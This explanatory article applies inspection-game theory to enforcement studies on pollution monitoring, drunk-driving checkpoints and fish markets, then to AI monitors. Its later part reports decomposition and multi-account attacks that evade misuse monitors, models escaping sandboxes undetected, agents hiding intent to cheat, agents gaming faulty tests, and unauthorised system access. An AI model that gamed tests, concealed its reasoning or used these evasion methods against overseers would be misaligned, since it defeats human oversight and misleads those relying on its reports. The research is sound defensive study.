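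Enforcers combined higher sanctions with a higher chance of detection when a person had chosen the sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it. On average, potential takers expected almost the same chance of detection at every sanction, which was right for sanctions drawn by the computer but wrong for those a person had chosen. Across all groups, though, 34 percent expected detection to become more likely as the sanction rose, 33 percent expected it to become less likely, and the rest expected no change or gave answers without a pattern.

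Higher sanctions still reduced taking, as Becker's calculation implies for someone whose estimate of the risk doesn't depend on the penalty. A heavy penalty deters potential thieves if they don't expect it to lead inspectors to check less, which may explain part of the result in Leipzig.

The experiment does not test the mixed equilibrium, because enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone, so a selfish enforcer would always have chosen the cheapest level of detection. Each group also played only once, so nobody could learn from experience. People who had to pay for sanctions rarely chose severe ones. A person chose the sanction in 151 groups and picked the highest in only four, so there is little evidence on how enforcers respond to it.

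### Clean air on the days that count

Violators can respond to an inspection schedule as well as to a penalty. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether counties meet national limits on fine particles in the air. Many monitoring sites collect these particles on filters that staff must change and analyse by hand. In the early 1990s, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured every sixth day and about $41,000 if it measured every day. The EPA therefore lets many sites measure every sixth day, and it publishes the year's dates in advance.

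In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days in a six-day cycle. The main comparison covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth, when it was measured.

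Something else could follow a six-day cycle, though there is no obvious candidate. Zou checked several places where nobody had a reason to respond to the calendar.

| Monitoring sites | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Every third day | under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Every day, compared on the same six-day calendar | none detected |
| Every sixth day, for pollutants without a legal limit | none detected |
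| 490 six-day sites before they closed | about 2.1% |
| The same sites after they closed | none detected |

After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have taken measurements and hardly changed on the others. So before the closure, somebody had been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to unmonitored ones. The air on unmonitored days was probably about as dirty as it would have been without any monitor.

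Zou suspects local governments of coordinating some of this, because they see the readings first and face penalties if a county fails. Cities can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. In data on 346 cities and other areas, a warning was about 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so warnings can't be the whole explanation. Counties with large gaps also tended to have many wood product manufacturers, whose industry pollutes, often runs below capacity, and can presumably postpone some work for a day.

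The study's main weakness is that it infers factories' behaviour from measurements of the air; nobody observed a factory turning down its boilers. The satellite passes at about 10:30 in the morning and measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide, whereas a ground monitor measures one spot for 24 hours. But the pattern of gaps is difficult to explain in any other way, and it agrees with the theory of violations that leave no trace. A filter cannot collect smoke from the day before, so monitoring on dates known in advance deters pollution only on those dates.

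More frequent measurement seems to help, since the gap was much smaller at sites that measured every third day. Zou still found a response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor. Moving every six-day site to daily measurement would have cost about $12 million a year.

The people who run a monitor can also switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou compared the times when monitors stopped working with local pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City collected 33 percent fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing is suspicious but cannot prove that anyone switched the monitors off on purpose.

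### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Zou could only compare schedules that the EPA had already set, but Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) assigned schedules at random. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* describes their work with the state police in Rajasthan, India, on a campaign against drunk driving at 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Some stations held no checkpoints and served as a control group. Some always used the road that the local chief thought best for catching drunk drivers, on the same day each week. Others rotated among the three best roads on random days. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week.

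Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 35 percent and nighttime deaths by 36 percent compared with the control group, during the campaign and the 90 days after it. The fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect. The difference between the two kinds of checkpoint is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Published accounts of the trial give different figures, though in all of them only the rotating checkpoints worked. The paper's abstract gives reductions of 17 and 25 percent for the rotating checkpoints, but the text gives those figures as averages for both kinds together. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by a research network that supported the trial, gives 29 and 30 percent for the rotating kind.

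At stations with a fixed checkpoint, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked, but this did not happen at stations with rotating checkpoints. Drivers apparently learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints but had no obvious way to avoid ones that moved.

One result fits this account less well. After the campaign, the police held a final checkpoint on the second-best road in each area. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers than in the control group. Where the checkpoint had always been on the best road, they caught 32 percent fewer, even though they had never checked the second-best road before. Many drivers seem to have taken a checkpoint on one road as a warning that other roads might be checked too. Those who kept driving drunk may have used smaller roads, which nobody was watching. Only 109 stations ran this final checkpoint,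 so the numbers are rough.

The trial's biggest weakness is that it cannot separate the effect of an unpredictable place from the effect of an unpredictable weekday, because the fixed checkpoints kept both constant and the rotating ones changed both. The accident records also don't include whether anyone had been drinking. However, the 2010 pilot and the larger 2011 campaign had very similar effects.

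Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of how drivers learn. In the model, drivers learn about the police only by going out and seeing whether they meet a checkpoint. The firmer a driver's earlier beliefs, the less one encounter changes them. Suppose a driver thinks a given road has a 50 percent chance of a checkpoint during a crackdown. If this is a vague guess, worth as much as two earlier nights of experience, meeting one checkpoint raises it to 67 percent. If it rests on the equivalent of 20 nights, the same checkpoint raises it to 52 percent. The estimates suggest that drivers in Rajasthan had very vague beliefs about the best road, so they learned quickly about checkpoints there.

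The best campaign in the fitted model depends on what drivers know at the start. With the beliefs drivers actually had, the police should continue the campaign for about 100 days, to convince people that even roads unlikely to have a checkpoint carry a risk. If drivers had known the campaign's intensity and length from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90 percent of the checkpoints on the favourite road. These results come from simulations, not the trial, but they agree with the theory of announced rules, in which the police gain from publishing the odds as long as each night's draw stays secret. The researchers considered testing this with a publicity campaign but could not be sure of reaching every driver in time.

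According to J-PAL, drivers slowly went back to their old habits, and the effect of the checkpoints was gone about 91 days after the last one. They went back sooner where checks had been more frequent, perhaps because they expected the police to lack the resources for another intense campaign soon.

### Fish vendors who learned from inspections

Fish vendors in Chile had more ways to hide a violation than drunk drivers in Rajasthan, who could learn where the police were but had few ways to seem sober at a checkpoint. Chile bans fishing for and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly assigned outdoor markets to receive government inspections during the ban. They also varied how often the inspectors came and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. To measure illegal sales, they sent surveyors who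 posed as shoppers and tried to buy hake.

Inspections reduced hake sales but did not end them. Inspections on a predictable schedule became less effective over time, as vendors learned the pattern and sold on other days and in other markets. The models of random timing predict this for violations that leave no trace. More surprisingly, frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones.

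Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit teaches a vendor two things. It raises the vendor's estimate of the chance of another visit, which discourages selling. It also shows how the inspectors work, for instance that they rarely look into the coolers at the back of the stall. Let *v* be the value of selling, Ω the fine, θ the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, *g* the chance that hiding the fish avoids the fine, and *c* the cost of hiding it. Then

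gain from selling openly = *v* − Ωθ

gain from selling secretly = *v* − Ωθ(1 − *g*) − *c*

If selling is worth 1 to a vendor, the fine is 4 and hiding costs 0.2, a vendor who knows no tricks stops selling once the chance of a visit exceeds 25 percent. A vendor who has learned to avoid 60 percent of the fines by hiding keeps selling until the chance exceeds 50 percent. Inspectors who come 40 percent of the time therefore deter only the inexperienced vendor, and vendors learn how to avoid fines from these visits. An inspector can therefore do better by making fewer visits, even if visits cost nothing.

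In the inspection games of the earlier sections, an inspection may miss a violation, but the chance of a miss stays the same however many inspections the violator has seen. The Chilean result suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong when violators watch inspectors at work. It is unclear how far the result extends, because it comes from one product and one short ban, and better-trained inspectors might have looked in the coolers. J-PAL reports that surprise checkpoints in Rajasthan worked better when they were more frequent, which makes sense if drivers had no similar way to hide violations. Banerjee and colleagues consider their estimates of the effect of frequency too imprecise to conclude much more.

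The trial also tested a campaign that told consumers about the ban and asked them not to buy hake. In an earlier, 2019 version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimated that the campaign was two thirds as effective as the best inspections, with nearly the same cost-effectiveness. The government chose to expand the campaign, which has no inspection routine for vendors to learn.

### Staying under a known limit

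The checkpoints and market visits provide evidence about timing but little about how people choose the size of a violation, since a driver in these data is either drunk or not and a vendor either sells hake or doesn't. Participants in the experiments couldn't take a little less to stay below an alarm level either, because those in Leipzig could take only 5 points or nothing, and those in the Red Cross experiment could take only the whole donation or nothing.

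The counties in Zou's study knew the pollution limits, one of which required the three-year average of fine particles to stay below 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Their response to monitoring depended on how close they were to exceeding this limit. After a month with an average above 15 micrograms, pollution was more than 7 percent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, but after a clean month there was no gap. Only the most recent month mattered, which suggests that people reacted to bad readings as they came in rather than following a long-term plan.

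By a rough calculation, if ground readings fell in the same proportion as the satellite's, a county averaging 16 micrograms on ordinary days could record just under 15 by cutting pollution by 7 percent on monitored days. It would have to make the cut on only one day in six, so its total pollution would fall by little more than 1 percent. Few counties could have kept this up for three years, since the gap appeared only after bad months, but a county near the limit would not have needed to continue that long.

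Adding up readings protects an inspector against slow violations only if the violator cannot choose which readings enter the sum. A thief cannot beat a cumulative-total test for nuclear material by spreading out the theft, but the accounting proof assumes that the total includes everything the thief takes, whichever month it is taken. The EPA's three-year average was close to such a test, but it left out five days in six, and the counties knew which days.

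Gradual escalation, in which a violator starts small and takes more as long as nothing happens, is harder to find in these studies. None of the experiments combined an alarm that accumulates evidence with a choice of how much to take each time. The Chilean vendors come closest, because they changed their behaviour step by step as they learned. They became better at hiding fish, but the trial was not designed to find out whether they also sold more of it after each week in which nothing happened.

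The theory's predictions about pace have therefore hardly been tested on people. For example, the most profitable steady theft against the CUSUM in the powder store is about 0.27 kg a week. Few people would probably find that figure, since the participants in Leipzig had a much simpler choice and were still stealing at a loss after 15 rounds. A fairly inexpensive laboratory experiment could check this by paying participants for what they take before an alarm and telling only some of them how the alarm works.

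## Tests of AI monitors against adaptive attackers

An AI monitor is usually a second AI model that reads another model's activity and gives it a suspicion score. If the score passes a set level, an alarm triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. This is a threshold monitor like the alarm on the fuel pipeline, but no formula gives its error rates, so researchers measure them by staging violations.

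The violator may be a person who uses a model to do harm, or a model that breaks its own rules. An inspection game can describe both cases, though some parts of the game are much clearer when the violator is a person.

### The game with an AI monitor

| | A person misuses a model | A model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| **What the inspector sees** | Requests, answers and account details | Actions, their results and often the model's written reasoning |
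| **Threshold** | A score above which the provider refuses, reviews or bans | A score above which the run stops or a person looks at it |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | An honest customer loses an answer or an account | Useful work stops and somebody has to read the record |
| **Penalty** | A ban, perhaps prosecution | Shutdown, fewer permissions or retraining, if the model minds any of these |
| **Commitment** | Automatic rules, which the provider can relax to keep customers | Automatic rules, which the developer can relax to get work done |
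| **Joining evidence** | Easy within one account, hard across accounts | Possible where one company keeps all the records, hard across companies |

Researchers usually set the thresholds in these tests by limiting false alarms. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, set its alarm level so that the monitor flagged 5 percent of runs in which an agent did only its assigned work. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running programs.) Other researchers allow 1 or 10 percent. These limits apply per run or request, not per unit of time, so the time between false alarms shrinks as traffic grows. A service that handles a million conversations a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of them has 10,000 false alarms a day.

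An automatic threshold partly commits the inspector, but the company that sets it also earns money from the users or needs the agent's work, so it may relax the threshold when alarms interfere with either. Because the monitor is itself a model, it can also fail by colluding with the model it monitors, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists among the ways monitoring can break down. The inspection games in the earlier sections don't include collusion, since their inspector always wants to catch the violator.

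Penalties are the least certain part of the comparison. Shutting down a run deters a model only if the model has a goal that the shutdown would block, such as continuing to run. Retraining changes a model's behaviour directly, so it works as a deterrent only if the model anticipates it and would prefer to avoid it. Retraining can also teach a model to hide its intent to cheat while it continues cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained agents against a monitor of their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

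### Returning users and many copies

A penalty deters a violator only if it exceeds what the violator gains before the alarm. For a banned user who can come back, the penalty is little more than the price and trouble of a new account. Suppose a user needs 20 answers for a project worth $1,000, a new account costs $10, and the provider bans each account after four useful answers on average. The user needs about five accounts, which cost $50 in total. Bans would deter this user only if each account cost more than $200.

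A new account also starts with a clean record. In the powder store, the CUSUM caught a steady theft of 1 kg a week after 6.4 weeks on average. If the thief could open a new set of books every week, the CUSUM would restart at zero each time, and detection would take about 160 weeks on average.

Many copies of a model can run at once. If a monitor misses 5 percent of attempts and 100 copies each make one, about five succeed, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent. If the copies share a goal, stopping the other 95 attempts does not undo the five that succeeded.

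Copies can also help the inspector, because they share the same training and one caught attempt is evidence about all of them. If the copies made their attempts one after another and the developer withdrew the whole model at the first alarm, an average of only about 0.05 attempts would succeed before that alarm. But withdrawing a model may hurt the developer far more than a small violation does, which would make the threat as hard to believe as one of massive retaliation against a small encroachment.

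### Judging one message or the whole conversation

A person can hide a harmful project from a monitor by splitting it into requests that each look harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that these attacks got more harmful help out of models than earlier methods did and stayed hidden from detectors that judge each prompt alone. Monitors that keep a history looked more promising.

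Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measure the difference in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark has 582 harmful projects, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. A model wrote the resulting conversations between a user and an agent. In one of them, the agent drafts an email to trick people into revealing their passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

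Pramod and colleagues also included prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, rather than from the user. The table gives results for four monitors, all running on the same model, with thresholds set to flag at most 10 percent of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Split-up projects flagged | First flag at the right time | Prompt injections flagged |
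|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind it | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Passages that a first step quotes from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

With the same limit on false alarms, a monitor that read the whole conversation for intent cut the share of missed projects from 22 to 4 percent. But it was useless against prompt injection, because even its strictest setting flagged 63 percent of harmless runs. The monitor that used the history to judge the agent's latest action did well on both.

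The "right time" runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completes the project. Nearly all the flags outside this window came too early, often at preparatory steps. For an inspector who wants to limit damage, an early alarm is better than a late one, so the low figures in the third column are less worrying than they look. But they suggest that the monitors react to harmful-sounding talk. When the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have started doing harm, most versions of the action-judging monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations.

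Keeping a history takes more computation. In a conversation of 70 messages, half of them by the agent, a monitor that looks only at the agent's current message reads 35 messages. One that rereads the whole conversation each time the agent writes reads 1,260, and one that rereads it at every message reads 2,485. Storing earlier computations can avoid much of this computation.

False alarms are probably the bigger obstacle. If 100 in 100,000 conversations were harmful, the best monitor in the table would catch 96 of them but flag nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Ordinary traffic might set off fewer false alarms, because the harmless conversations in the benchmark resemble the harmful ones, but a provider would still need a much stricter threshold.

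The attackers in this benchmark could not choose their pace. Their requests were already in the transcripts, and in one version Pramod and colleagues inserted unrelated requests into about half of the gaps. They chose each threshold partly by looking at the test results, which biases the timing figures in the monitor's favor, and then kept it fixed. They say the benchmark does not measure robustness to a deliberate adversary. More generally, a monitor's measured miss rate depends on how well the attacks were prepared, according to *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026).

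Pramod and colleagues cite a result that is closer to the theory of pace. Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) found that an agent spreading a hidden task over several code submissions evaded monitors that only saw more history, but not one that tracked the build-up of suspicion. That monitor resembles an inspector who adds up old readings instead of just keeping them on file.

### Requests from many accounts

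A history of requests helps a monitor only if it can link requests from the same user. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study an attacker who sends each part of a project from a different account and combines the answers elsewhere. If three accounts ask for parts A, B and C, the accounts may belong to one attacker or to three people who each have an innocent use for one part. The provider sees the same requests in both cases, and Sun and colleagues prove that no analysis of those requests can distinguish them.

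The provider can still refuse some requests for these parts. If honest users and attackers look alike, though, a rule that refuses the attacker's request for a part with a certain probability refuses each honest request for it with the same probability. To stop a project, the provider only has to withhold one part, and the cheapest choice is the part that the fewest honest users want. Adding up these smallest numbers over all projects gives *D*, the number of honest requests the provider would have to refuse to stop every project. If it is willing to refuse only *B* of them on average, and the attacker tries once for each part, the attacker's chance of success is at least

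1 − *B*/*D*

Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming projects that a model refuses when asked directly, and collected 11,393 honest requests for the parts used in those projects. Here *D* is 1,998, or 17.5 percent of the honest requests. A provider that refuses no more than 1 percent of them can refuse 114, so the attacker succeeds at least 94 percent of the time. The provider's best defence under this limit is to withhold the rarest part of every project with a probability of about 6 percent, and otherwise to withhold nothing. If everyone may try up to five times for each part, the attacker's chance of success is almost 99 percent by the formula for retries.

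The 1 percent limit applies only to honest requests for these particular parts. If such requests made up 1 percent of all honest traffic, refusing 17.5 percent of them would affect less than 0.2 percent of that traffic. Some providers might accept that, though they would turn away about one in six of the honest users who need these parts. Sun and colleagues also prove that retries do not change the trade-off at all if the provider counts a user as turned away only when every attempt fails.

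The provider does much better if honest users return through accounts it recognises and the attacker always uses new ones. It can then refuse the first request from any new account and lose few honest customers. This works against an attacker with a fixed plan, but a patient one could open accounts early and let them age.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. If they find a way of asking that gets through with probability *r* and try it up to *R* times for each of *n* parts, their chance of completing the project is

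[1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*]^*n*

With four parts and *r* at 50 percent, an attacker succeeds 6 percent of the time with one attempt per part and 88 percent of the time with five attempts per part. In the experiments, attackers succeeded 47 percent of the time when they always presented their requests the same way, and 99.4 percent of the time when they used a standard learning method whose only feedback was whether each request had passed.

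Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including some that grouped similar requests across accounts and some that recorded which parts had already been given out. They let a policy refuse up to 1 percent of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5 percent of unrelated requests. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of project new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99 percent of the time with one attempt and always with two. A hypothetical monitor with information on which accounts shared their answers stopped every project without refusing any honest requests.

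These attackers could vary their wording, accounts, padding and number of retries. Timing appears in the theory but not in the tested attacks. The thresholds were set in advance on other projects and did not change when attackers adapted. The formula covers every possible policy under its assumptions, so it is more general than a measured failure rate, but it isn't an equilibrium of an inspection game. The attacker loses nothing when the provider refuses a request, so nothing deters it. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, imposing a cost on new ones, or controlling how people use the answers. In the $1,000 example, a higher price for new accounts would make a ban costly to the attacker.

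### Searching stored records

A developer has an advantage over a customs patrol because it can record everything its models do and search the records later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a search in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. That search overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August 2026 Anthropic found a fourth case there, dating from January.

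Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9 percent), which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence of how many cases such a search misses, because a method that caught only half of all cases would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

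These incidents illustrate delayed detection, but they are not examples of a violator choosing its pace. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. The January incident left a complete record, yet nobody found it for about seven months. A search of stored records can combine evidence across sessions, which a monitor of single runs cannot do, but it may come too late to prevent the harm.

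### Models that reveal less

Many developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down during a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but warned that models might learn to alter it when they know it is being monitored.

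By the end of the year, this source of evidence was getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on its tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the results for a general audience, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

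AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. A newer model from an undisclosed developer reached 32 percent, so the rate has not risen with every new model. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

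OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can do more unwritten reasoning, as can models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, and training on text from other models can both increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

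A model can become harder to monitor without trying to evade the monitor. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), models trained to take on a seemingly harmless persona produced reasoning that was less informative to monitors, although the training involved no concealment. As with deliberate evasion, each step gives the inspector less evidence, so the detection delay is longer at any given pace.

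Announcing the monitor can have a similar effect. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. In the inspection games, announcing a rule changes the violator's choice but not the evidence. If announcing a monitor also shortens the written reasoning it checks, the inspector has to weigh better deterrence against worse detection.

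AISI's sandbox test measured a fall in detection when models were told to violate. The models could choose their actions within a run, but they could not wait for months or spread an escape over many runs, and nobody adjusted the monitor in response. An equilibrium would also depend on how often a model chose to violate and how the inspector responded. In the four-cell game, if an inspection's chance of catching a violation fell from 85 to 55 percent, the inspection rate would rise from 24 to 36 percent and the violation rate from 12 to 18 percent. An inspector who could announce its rule would still prevent all violations by inspecting slightly more than 36 percent of the time. The same fall in detection can therefore lead to more violations or only to more inspections. Predicting which will happen requires knowing what the model gains and loses, which none of these tests measures.

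### Cheats that spread after rejection

Vaid's experiments bear more directly on deterrence because the agents could choose whether to cheat. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

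In most of the experiments, the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7 percent of them cheated, but 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 34 percent of the agents still cheated.

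So catching a cheat gave little protection while other agents could still read it. One of Vaid's explanations is that the record showed agents how to cheat, since it contained working code that passed the faulty test. The Chilean fish vendors had similarly learned from inspections how to avoid a fine. Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

The result does not imply that penalties fail to deter AI agents. Rejection was hardly a penalty, because the agent lost only the acceptance of its work. Most of the experiments used a fixed automatic rule for accepting work, which also labelled honest code "rejected" if it failed the faulty test. The agents did not know how likely they were to be caught, and the set-up did not specify what they stood to gain or lose. They could choose whether and how to cheat, but each agent made one submission per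 round and had no reason to start small or wait.

In one experiment, a line under the accepted cheat in the record reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. This is compatible with deterrence, but the line reported the reversal and the penalty together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The agent reading the record also had to infer from another agent's penalty that it might be penalised too.

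Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so there was no cheating by that model to deter.

Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejections, provided they came early. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two warnings. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated.
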